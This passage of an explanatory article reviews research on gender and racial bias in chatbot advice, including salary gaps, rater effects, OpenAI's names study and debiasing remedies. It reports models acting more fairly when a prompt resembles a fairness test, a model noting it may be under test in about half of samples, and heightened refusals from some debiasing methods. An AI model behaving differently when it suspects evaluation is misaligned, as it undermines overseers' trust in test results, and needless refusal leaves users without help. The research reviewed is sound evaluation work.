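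A bias in women's favour can also come from an ordinary stereotype, without any over-correction. A model that associates women with care might favour them for healthcare jobs, which would fit the *JobFair* result, and one that associates men with aggression might blame men more readily for a quarrel. Such stereotypes can't explain all the hiring results, though, because An and colleagues found higher scores for women both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few.

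Some social views may also be more common than others in the training text. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, women's advantage was larger when the candidate came from California or New York than when the candidate came from Florida, Georgia or Texas, although the prompt didn't mention politics. The comparison covers just five states, so this is only weak evidence that the model adjusts to the attitudes it associates with a place.

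To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same résumés to a model before and after post-training and ask both versions for an interview decision, a score and a salary. The preference for women should be weaker or absent in the earlier version if post-training causes it, and already present if it comes from the training text.

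## Where do the differences come from, and are they bias or forecasts?

A chatbot can recommend lower salaries to women without being instructed to. The gap can arise from the way language models learn to predict text, and later training can widen, shrink or reverse it. Some people object that a lower figure for a woman isn't bias, because it accurately forecasts what employers will pay her. To judge that objection, we need to know what the models learned and what they learned it from.

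### How text prediction produces a gap

Pre-training repeatedly adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the actual next word of a text. Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of passages about female and male marketing managers who state their salary. Of the passages about women, 60% give $100,000 and 40% give $110,000, and the percentages are reversed for men.

A model that ignores gender can do no better than give each figure a probability of 50%. Developers measure its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word, which here is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. A model that uses gender has a lower average error:

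−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

Training therefore pushes the model to use gender, like any other clue that improves its predictions. After training, the model's salary figures average $104,000 when users mention that they are women and $106,000 when they mention that they are men.

The model's temperature setting, which controls how randomly it chooses words, can enlarge or hide this gap. At a very low temperature the model always gives its most likely figure, so the woman gets $100,000, the man gets $110,000 and the gap grows from $2,000 to $10,000. If 55% of the passages about men had given $100,000, both would get $100,000 and the gap would disappear, even though the probabilities would still differ.

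A gap can also arise when women and men with the same experience earn exactly the same. Suppose marketing managers with five years of experience earn $100,000 and those with ten years earn $120,000, but the text portrays 60% of the women and only 50% of the men as having five years. If the user doesn't mention her experience, the model has to average over both possibilities:

women: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 120,000 = $108,000

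men: 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 120,000 = $110,000

This gap closes once the user states her experience. The gap in the first example might remain even then, because the model has linked gender directly to salary.

The exact question a user asks is rarely in a model's training data. The model combines patterns from many kinds of text, so a first name or a mention of a husband can also change the salary it suggests.

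### What the training text contains

Years before ChatGPT existed, researchers showed that software picks up such associations. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017). Word embeddings represent each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words that appear in similar contexts are close together. The researchers measured distances between words, much as psychologists measure people's reaction times to test for associations. Men's names were closer to words about careers, women's names were closer to words about family, and European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were.

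The distances between words also reflected facts. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), Narayanan explains that the team could accurately predict the percentage of women in 50 occupations from how close each occupation's name was to feminine words. He writes that some associations are prejudices and others are true, and that algorithms have no good way of telling them apart.

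However, women can be scarcer in text about work than in the actual workforce. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found this in the training text of the model OLMo, which its developer has published. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

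The model exaggerated the imbalance. The more common gender in each occupation accounted for an average of about 75% of the gendered mentions in the training text and 85% of the gendered texts the model wrote before post-training. Part of the increase may come from the counting method, because the researchers discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders. The results also concern who holds a job, not what it pays.

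Experience is more closely related to pay, and distortion in how it is portrayed is easier to prove. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube with the US census. The women in them were younger than the men, although the census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The same pattern appeared in nine language models. In GPT-2, for example, the more strongly a role such as "intern" or "chairman of the board" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

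The researchers then had GPT-4o Mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half with women's names and half with men's. The fictional women were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. When the prompt gave no name, the applicants' age and experience fell between the women's and the men's.

This could lower salary advice in the way the second example describes. If each year of experience adds 2% to pay, having 0.92 fewer years lowers a $120,000 salary by about $2,200. GPT-4o Mini was also one of the models that Sorokovikova and colleagues asked for salary advice, and their prompt left out experience. But the assumption can't explain gaps that remain when the prompt specifies the candidate's experience, as it did in the second experiment by Born and colleagues.

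Guilbeault and colleagues did not show that online text caused GPT-4o Mini's assumption. They tested only the finished model, so post-training may also have contributed.

### What raters and personalisation may add

In post-training, people often compare two answers and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly. A person who rates salary advice to a woman doesn't see what a man would have been told, so $147,000 looks as sensible as $150,000. Raters can therefore overlook a gap that the model already has.

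They could also create one. Suppose that when the user is a woman, raters choose the lower of two salary figures 55% of the time, perhaps because it seems safer. The reward model learns to score the lower figure higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

A standard form of reinforcement learning then multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the lower figure by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. With a β of 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, so a chatbot that used to give each figure half the time would now give the lower one in 88% of its answers. So a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot, though nobody knows whether raters have this particular preference.

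The available evidence on raters points the other way. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human votes from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on each other's comments. They then showed the models two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". On legal questions, a reward model based on Llama 2 preferred the woman's copy about 90% of the time.

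The underlying models had different preferences before this training, but afterwards they all favoured the woman's copy, which is good evidence that the preference came from the votes. However, the added sentence described the person giving the advice, not the person asking for it. The experiment therefore shows that human ratings can introduce a gender bias, but not that they lower the salaries chatbots recommend to women.

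The models' advice may also follow traditional roles so closely because it is tuned to what a typical woman or man would be expected to like. Born and colleagues suggest this explanation but say their experiment can't establish it. Personalisation could have a similar effect. Developers want a chatbot to use information about a user, which helps when it adapts an explanation to a nurse's training. But it could also use the nurse's gender when answering a question about pay, where gender should not matter.

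### Which experiments could find the source?

The salary audits can't separate these sources because they compare the answers of a finished model. A $3,000 gap could come from the training text, the raters, the system prompt or the way the software picks words. The last two are the easiest to check, since a researcher can change the system prompt or the temperature and repeat the audit.

To test whether the training text affects bias, researchers have to change the text and train the model again. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) did this on a small scale with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. After further training on text with balanced numbers of women and men, a measure of BERT's preference between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. This shows that the text affects the bias, but BERT doesn't give advice, and repeating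 the experiment with a large chatbot would be very expensive.

A cheaper method is to compare versions of one model from different stages of training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Each stage of post-training made the model more likely to write about a woman. By the last stage, the odds of this were 3.14 times those of the original version, which would raise a 50% share of stories about women to 76%.

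The researchers also searched the text used in the first of those stages. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, so neither count explains the shift. Counting words in training text is therefore an unreliable way to find the source of a bias. The pattern may be specific to OLMo, since *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German test of gender bias, found no consistent difference between models with and without such tuning.

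Nobody appears to have asked the saved versions of a model for salary advice. A researcher could give each version of OLMo 3 the salary prompts that Born and colleagues used and see at which stage of training the gap appears. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the versions saved during training.

### Do the lower figures match real pay?

A Birchtree blog post raises the forecasting objection, arguing that the model is predicting that society will probably judge a woman to be worth less, rather than making that judgement itself. On this view, employers are at fault, and a chatbot that hid the pay gap would be less accurate.

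The objection that chatbots are forecasting pay rather than showing bias holds only if the gap in their advice matches the gap in pay between women and men with the same job and similar qualifications. Audits of chatbots' salary advice don't measure real pay, so they can't confirm this.

*Generating the Modal Worker* gives a median gap of about $7,000 within an occupation, taken from official US data. In the second experiment by Born and colleagues, three of the four models had gaps well below that, and Claude's was more than twice that amount. The comparison is rough because a single occupation includes jobs at large and small companies, and people with two and with twenty years of experience. The gap between equally qualified people in the same job is probably smaller than $7,000, which would make Claude's figure even harder to defend as a forecast.

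The gaps also differ too much between models to all be accurate forecasts of the same difference in pay. Claude's was ten times as large as Llama's for the same candidates. A forecast also shouldn't depend on who asks for it, but Geiger and colleagues found a clear gap in men's favour when the employee asked and no such gap when the employer did. However, the two prompts also signalled gender differently.

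The résumés that GPT-4o Mini wrote are a more direct counterexample. They presented women as younger than men, but the census gives no reason to assume that about the workforce. A salary forecast based on that assumption would be wrong even if the model had learned exactly how experience affects pay.

### Is a forecast the right answer?

The users in these audits want an opening offer or a target for a negotiation. Negotiating is meant to change the result, so a woman couldn't work out what to ask for from even a perfect forecast of her pay.

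Suppose an employer offers a woman $96,000 and an equally qualified man $100,000, and each negotiation ends halfway between the offer and the request. To end up with $105,000, they would have to ask for

woman: 2 × 105,000 − 96,000 = $114,000

man: 2 × 105,000 − 100,000 = $110,000

The woman has to ask for $4,000 more than the man because the employer's offer is biased against her. A chatbot that based its advice on a forecast of her lower pay would instead tell her to ask for less. If both the offer and her request were $4,000 lower than the man's, she would end up with $101,000, adding another example of a woman earning less.

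Real negotiations don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that the same forecast can support opposite advice. The o3 answer used the forecast this way when it told a woman to ask for more to offset the pay gap. Anyone who defends a lower request therefore needs a further reason why a woman should accept the gap instead of trying to close it.

### Could penalties for negotiating justify a lower figure?

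One possible reason is that asking for more is riskier for women. Negotiation researchers have long studied whether employers react worse to women who negotiate than to men who do. If employers do, asking for a lower salary might protect women from that reaction.

Whether it does depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a woman has an offer of $100,000. If she asks for more, she will normally get $105,000, but there is a probability *q* that the employer withdraws the offer and she has to take another job at $80,000. Her expected pay is

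105,000 × (1 − *q*) + 80,000 × *q*

Negotiating raises expected pay above $100,000 as long as *q*, the chance that the employer withdraws the offer, is below 20%. If employers withdraw 5% of offers when men negotiate and 10% when women do, the expected pay is $103,750 for a man and $102,500 for a woman. The higher risk costs her $1,250 on average, but she should still negotiate. Advising women to ask for less would make sense only if their risk were above 20% and men's were below it, or if women had much more to lose.

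A manager who resents a woman's salary request might give her worse assignments for years, a penalty that is harder to put into a formula than a withdrawn offer. The risk may also depend more on how she asks than on the amount, in which case she needs help with wording rather than a smaller number.

Above all, a chatbot that lowers a woman's figure to protect her from being penalized for asking would have to tell her so. If it replies with only a dollar amount, she can't weigh the risk herself or point out that she already has a second offer. The salary audits don't show that the models took such penalties into account. The penalties also can't explain why the models gave parental leave a higher priority for women, since asking for leave is a request too.

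### Accurate averages and individual women

A second version of the objection is that women may value flexible hours more than men do on average, in which case the models would be right to rank flexibility higher for women. Born and colleagues reply that this would still be statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to her group's average, whether or not that average is accurate.

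An accurate average can also be a poor guide to one person. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would give up some pay for flexible hours. A chatbot that recommends flexibility to every woman and higher pay to every man gives the wrong advice to 40% of each group. It could do far better by asking users whether they would make that trade. Employers who rely on group averages can at least argue that they can't easily find out more about an applicant, but a chatbot is already talking to the person it advises.

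Preferences aren't fixed either. They depend partly on workplace norms and on who expects to care for children, as Born and colleagues point out. Born and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms become more similar when people see clearly how much later pay those terms will cost them. Advice that puts parental leave first and equity last doesn't show a woman that cost.

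### When ignoring differences is a mistake

A chatbot may sometimes be right to take gender into account. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that fairness research has concentrated too much on identical treatment. Of 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models, 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. A model can do well on those 32 tests and still get facts wrong. Claude, for example, answered incorrectly that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

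The researchers distinguish descriptive questions, about how the world is, from normative ones, about how it should be. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, four descriptive and four normative. For half the questions in each set, the right answer is to treat two groups differently, and for the other half it is to treat them the same. One question is whether a synagogue may restrict its search for a new director to certain religious groups, which US law allows.

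They calculated two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness checks whether the model draws distinctions only where it should: it divides those right answers by themselves plus all the cases in the second half where the model wrongly treated the groups differently. If a model gets 700 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 300 of the second 1,000, it scores 0.7 on both:

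700 / 1,000 = 0.7 and 700 / (700 + 300) = 0.7

Two models that scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased could make them less accurate. Some that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it after being given this instruction.

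Salary advice involves both kinds of question. "Do women earn less in this job?" is descriptive, and a chatbot that ignored gender would leave out something a woman might want to know before she negotiates. "What should I ask for?" is partly normative, because the answer depends on whether the aim is to match what women usually get or to get as much as the employer would pay anyone. Narayanan made a similar distinction about word embeddings in 2016, proposing to leave a system's information about the world intact and control whether the system acts on it. A chatbot could tell a woman about the pay gap and still give her the same target as a man.

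The hardest case is a chatbot that advises a woman to ask for a higher salary than a man. In the negotiation where the employer's first offer to the woman was $4,000 too low, the advice that led to equal pay was for her to ask for $4,000 more than the man. A counterfactual audit that treats every difference as bias would count that extra $4,000 against the chatbot, just as it would count a $4,000 reduction.

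## What does safety training remove, and what does it leave?

Post-training can change how a model treats women and men, as the stories written by successive versions of OLMo 3 showed. The best evidence that it reduces bias comes from OpenAI, where Eloundou and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT requests under different names. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare in the finished models and several times more common in versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

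### Real requests under different names

The researchers used 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. A language model sorted requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks cover only about a third of what people ask, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all requests. They replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

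The model under test answered each request twice for names typical of women and twice for names typical of men, which gave four pairs to compare. GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer in each pair to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. At first the researchers told GPT-4o which answer belonged to which group, and it labelled nearly every difference harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups, so GPT-4o also had to identify which answer the stereotype would assign to the woman.

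Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. Take the request for five projects in "ECE", and suppose the model suggests early childhood education in 60% of its answers to women and 40% of its answers to men, and engineering in the rest. A random pair then matches the stereotype 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and reverses it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. The researchers subtract one from the other:

0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20

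If the model suggested education to everyone half the time, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype, 25% would reverse it, and the net rate would be zero.

In the random sample of requests, the net rate was below 0.1% of pairs. Open-ended tasks had higher rates. Story writing had the highest, above 2% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but none of the five newer models reached 1% on any task. GPT-4o also rated GPT-4o mini's answers on accuracy, clarity and seven other qualities, and the ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

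A separate search for consistent differences, harmful or not, found some. When GPT-4o was asked which of two answers used simpler language, it chose the one written for a woman's name 52.1% of the time. Few users would notice such a small difference, and people agreed only loosely with GPT-4o about which answers were simpler.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

The researchers compared four finished models with earlier versions that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison covered 19 kinds of request, including career advice, performance reviews, medical advice and poems. Harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent in the finished models. A line fitted to all the results gives the finished models a rate about a fifth of that of the earlier versions.

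One user had asked, "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told "Anthony" that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

Some of the improvement may therefore come from better answers in general. When a question has one right answer, a model that finds it will tell everyone the same thing. But better answers can't explain why stereotypes also became rarer in poems and stories, which have no right answer. A request for salary advice is more like those tasks than like arithmetic.

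The comparison shows that the later stages of training together greatly reduced one kind of bias, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. The starting models had already learned from examples of good answers, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other measures taken after that stage may have helped.

### How can the salary gap survive?

The study included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Geiger and colleagues found that versions of both models recommended salaries about 1% higher to he/him users than to she/her users. The two results are compatible because they measure different things.

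OpenAI's overall rate averages over everything people ask. If one request in 1,000 asked for a salary figure, and the net rate of stereotyped pairs among those requests were 20%, those requests would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, which could still be below 0.1%.

The rate also counts only harmful stereotypes, and the researchers told GPT-4o to disregard minor differences. A model that always recommended $150,000 to men and $147,000 to women would get a perfect score if GPT-4o treated the $3,000 gap as minor.

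When answers vary, as they usually do, the result depends on how large a difference must be for the grader to count it. The table uses the earlier example, in which the two groups' answers average $150,000 and $147,000, each with a standard deviation of $10,000.

| Smallest difference that counts | Pairs with a lower figure for the woman | Pairs with a higher figure for the woman | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
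| Any | 58.4% | 41.6% | 16.8% |
| $20,000 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| $30,000 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The advice gap is $3,000 in every row. An audit that averages thousands of salary figures would detect it, but a grader checking single pairs for glaring differences would miss most of it.

The gender signal was also weak. Eloundou and colleagues used only a first name, whereas many salary audits state the user's gender or pronouns. In some runs, they put the name in ChatGPT's custom instructions, a profile users can write about themselves. ChatGPT presents this profile to the model with a warning that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests. When the name came from ChatGPT's memory instead, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high, though still low.

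### Were racial stereotypes rarer or harder to detect?

GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes by race than by gender. An exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The accuracy of these results depends on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers also had people rate a sample of the same kind of pairs and tried models from other companies as graders.

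The table shows how closely each grader's ratings correlated with the average human rating.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The gender results are well supported, since three models from different companies gave ratings close to the human ones. For Hispanic users, GPT-4o's ratings agreed poorly with people's. The researchers write that graders from other model families did not agree substantially better, but Llama's correlation with human ratings in that comparison was twice GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people saw or reported some that they didn't, so the low rates it reported are weak evidence of how ChatGPT treated Hispanic users.

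### Kind words and harsh judgements

A model can describe a group favourably and still judge its members harshly. Hofmann and colleagues showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* in 2024. When asked directly about Black people, models trained with human feedback gave mostly favourable descriptions. When shown text in African American English, with no mention of race, and asked what the writer was like, they gave much more negative descriptions than they did for writers of standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, as described earlier, recommended harsher criminal sentences for them.

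Training on human feedback improved what the models openly wrote about Black people but did not remove their prejudice against African American English. This is likely because raters easily recognise an open insult but can overlook a slightly worse suggestion, just as they can overlook a slightly lower salary figure.

The newest model in that experiment was GPT-4, so the results can't show how current chatbots behave. The more recent test by Tonneau and colleagues measured advice to users instead of judgements of their character. It suggests that dialect can still affect a model's answers, though the size of the effect varies between models.

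Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They adapted a psychological test of implicit associations in which models paired words with names or groups. Models whose answers rejected stereotypes when asked directly still made stereotyped pairings, such as women's names with home and men's names with work.

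Such pairings are weaker evidence of unfair treatment than a biased decision. A person who knows a stereotype and rejects it could still produce the stereotypical pairings, because the task gives little other basis for choosing. The evidence on whether these associations affect decisions is mixed. In their review of earlier research, Eloundou and colleagues report that Bai's team also found significant bias in decisions by GPT-4 and other models. But the same review cites Morehouse and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had such associations but that they had little effect on tasks such as evaluating cover letters.

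### Hiding a person's group in a puzzle

Names and dialects identify a group less openly than explicit labels do, but they also differ from labels in other ways. To vary only how openly the group is identified, *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) uses logic puzzles whose solutions reveal each person's gender and race.

The experiment used 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two options. Three people judged which option was better for a person described in the dilemma. In the first version, the model chose an option without any demographic information. In the second, the prompt listed four people with labels such as "man, Asian" and asked what to do if the person in the dilemma was the first of them, then the second, and so on. In the third, the model had to work out the same labels from clues such as "A and B have the same gender" and "B is a man if and only if B is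 Hispanic".

The researchers then counted how often the demographic information changed the model's decision. With labels, telling the model that the person was a woman turned 13.9% of the unfavourable decisions favourable and 11.2% of the favourable ones unfavourable. With the hardest puzzles, the figures were 14.2% and 15.1%. On average across the three genders, the rate of changes against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the rate in the person's favour by only 0.9.

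The table shows the rate of favourable changes minus the rate of unfavourable ones, in percentage points. It averages the results for 13 of the 14 models, leaving out one because it declined to give a usable answer to 91.3% of the questions.

| Person in the dilemma | Openly labelled | Hidden in a puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Woman | +2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Non-binary person | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
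| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.9 |

Shafiei and colleagues call this pattern performative compliance. They argue that training teaches a model to be careful when a prompt looks like a fairness test, and that the model becomes less careful when the label disappears. Every model correctly identified both gender and race in at least 91% of cases, and leaving out the other cases didn't change the result, so failure to solve the puzzles doesn't explain it.

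Hiding the label made decisions less favourable to every group, including men and White people, but the differences between groups changed much less. Women's advantage over men shrank from 2.3 points to 1.8, and Black people's disadvantage compared with White people grew from 0.9 points to 1.3. Only Hispanic people fell clearly further behind, from 2.9 points below White people to 5.0. The experiment shows that a visible label tends to make models more lenient, but gives little evidence that hiding it brings out discrimination against women or Black people.

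The shift could also come from solving the puzzle itself, which may change how a model answers a moral question. To check this, the researchers gave the models puzzles without demographic content and signalled the person's group separately. For the most advanced models, the missing label accounted for the shift. For the smaller open models, which had the largest shifts, solving a puzzle explained most of the change. Qwen3 VL 8B's balance for women fell from −6.3 to −16.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from −1.4 to −3.5. GPT-4o's rose from −1.1 to +6.8.

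The shift is also less certain for any single group than the averages suggest. It was most consistent for women, whose balance fell in 11 of 13 models. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, but the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight groups. When the researchers replaced the puzzles with first names, most models shifted in the same direction. This makes a similar shift more plausible in ordinary conversations, where people rarely state their race.

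### What OpenAI checks before a release

OpenAI turned the names study into a regular test, the first-person fairness evaluation. The company publishes a report on safety tests, called a system card, with each major model. The GPT-5.5 card lists the evaluation, and the GPT-5.6 card describes how it works. The user gives a name typical of women or men, such as Ashley or Brian, and the model greets the user by that name. The user then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale", and GPT-4o compares the answers for harmful stereotypes.

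The test uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. If a model had a net rate of 2% on the test, OpenAI would report 0.2% in the card. OpenAI presents the results in a chart and doesn't discuss them.

This selection makes the test good at showing whether new models still have GPT-4o mini's problems, but less suited to finding new problems. A newer model might write fairy tales without stereotypes but treat women worse on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well. Dividing by ten would then make its bias look smaller than it is, because that factor assumes the selected requests are still much harder than the rest.

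The test could detect a stereotyped piece of career advice, but its score doesn't compare the average salaries a model recommends to women and men. OpenAI could add that comparison cheaply by asking the same salary question a few thousand times under different names and publishing the two averages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no chapter on bias among its ten main chapters. OpenAI may have moved or replaced its bias test, or stopped using it because new models score too well. The missing chapter doesn't show whether Astra is more or less biased than GPT-5.6.

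If models behave better when a prompt looks like a test, developers' results could also be too favourable. According to OpenAI, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Those tests concerned deception and sabotage, so the rate could be very different for a request for a fairy tale. Shafiei and colleagues measured only how decisions changed with the label, so their results can't show whether the models recognised a fairness test either.

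### Less bias everywhere, or only where people look?

This evidence may mean that training removes bias only in the forms that developers test for. That would fit the findings of Hofmann and colleagues, who tested models that had learned to describe Black people favourably but not to judge speakers of African American English fairly. It would also fit the salary studies, in which GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended higher salaries to men. Both models came out long after researchers had begun to test for gender stereotypes.

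The other reading is that training reduces bias in general, but unevenly. The names study supports this reading. OpenAI added the test to its internal evaluations only because of the study, so its developers are unlikely to have tuned the earlier models to pass it. The models still improved on all 19 kinds of request, with first names as the only sign of gender. The pain audit also counts against the first reading, because replacing stated race with a name did not reveal a consistent disadvantage for Black or Hispanic patients.

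The second reading is more convincing, though "unevenly" can mean several things. In the investment study by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 responded to gender labels but not significantly to race labels. Training can also push a model past equal treatment, as over-correction in hiring decisions may show. A model that rarely produces stereotypes in stories may therefore still give women and men different salary advice.

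Nobody has measured how much training changes the salary gap. If reinforcement learning reduced it as much as it reduced harmful stereotypes in the names study, a model that now recommends $3,000 less to women would have recommended about $15,000 less before reinforcement learning. If training affected only the kinds of answers that raters recognise as sexist, the gap could have been $3,000 before training as well.

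## Which other remedies have been tried, and do they work?

Safety training leaves gaps in salary advice, so researchers have tried other remedies. Anyone can tell a chatbot to be fair or withhold personal details from it, but only someone with access to the model can retrain it or edit its internal activity. Most tests of these remedies concern hiring or factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about salary advice.

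### Telling a model to be fair

In early tests with short invented cases or plain résumés, adding a sentence or two against discrimination to the prompt nearly eliminated the differences between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests and then made the prompts more realistic. They gave models real IT résumés under names that suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

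When the prompt contained little else, interview rates differed by about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps grew to as much as 12 points, and whenever one appeared, it favoured Black or female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta.

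These gaps were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, Meta's description no longer produced a measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. Reading the reasoning didn't help either, because Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the sign of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

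The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to explain the gaps. The prompts still contained the anti-bias instructions, so the main results can't show whether the instructions reduced the gaps, had no effect or helped cause them. Most of the prompts also lacked a job description, which a real recruiter would normally include.

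An older experiment suggests that such instructions can widen a gap. Gerszberg and colleagues repeated their hiring questions with a request for reasons, a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, or both. None of these consistently reduced the gender gaps. When the prompts used women's and men's names, chance alone would have produced GPT-3.5's original gap in hiring decisions about 1% of the time. With the diversity statement, that probability fell to practically zero for the same number of queries, so the gap had almost certainly grown. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate.

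Instructions are just as unreliable outside hiring. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told three models not to use the user's identity, then measured how much the models' performance varied across 18 identities. The instruction reduced this variation by 73% on a test of general knowledge, but nearly all of the reduction came from one model. It reduced the variation by about 10% on two other knowledge tests, and increased it by 32% on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

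Stronger measures can make a model refuse to answer. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) tested several ways of teaching models to counter cognitive biases. On 50 open-ended prompts, one of them lowered a harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 6. But the refusal score rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and the score for specific answers fell from 1.66 to 0.34. Another version kept the refusal score at 0.10 but lowered harm only to 0.76. Refusing to name a salary would keep a chatbot from giving women lower figures, but it wouldn't help them negotiate.

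*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* points out that instructions to be fair are limited by the model's own understanding of bias. A model might follow such an instruction by avoiding insults and still put parental leave at the top of its suggestions for every woman, because that seems considerate.

### Hiding the user's group

Another approach is to remove signs of the user's group from a question before the model answers it. Zhang and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. It searches the question for phrases such as "As a senior", has a language model judge whether each one affects the information needed for the answer, and removes those that don't. An optional last step adapts the answer's tone to the user and checks that the content has stayed the same.

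Without that last step, the system reduced the variation between identities by an average of 77%. But most of the original variation was small. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, scores for the different identities were on average less than one percentage point from the mean. The system looks for stated identities, so it could miss one implied by dialect or by an earlier conversation about a pregnancy.

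Removing names from a résumé has the same weakness. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included Meta's description, the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, but editing the models' internals to target race greatly reduced the gap, so race probably accounts for much of it. An employer could delete the college too, but that would remove a qualification that may be relevant to the job.

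Chatbot users face a similar trade-off. Switching off memory stops a saved name or a mention of maternity leave from affecting the next answer. But the user then has to retype her degree, experience and current pay, and leaving these out could widen the gap. Omitting her gender does little harm when she asks about salary, but she could miss a warning about a possible pregnancy when she asks about abdominal pain.

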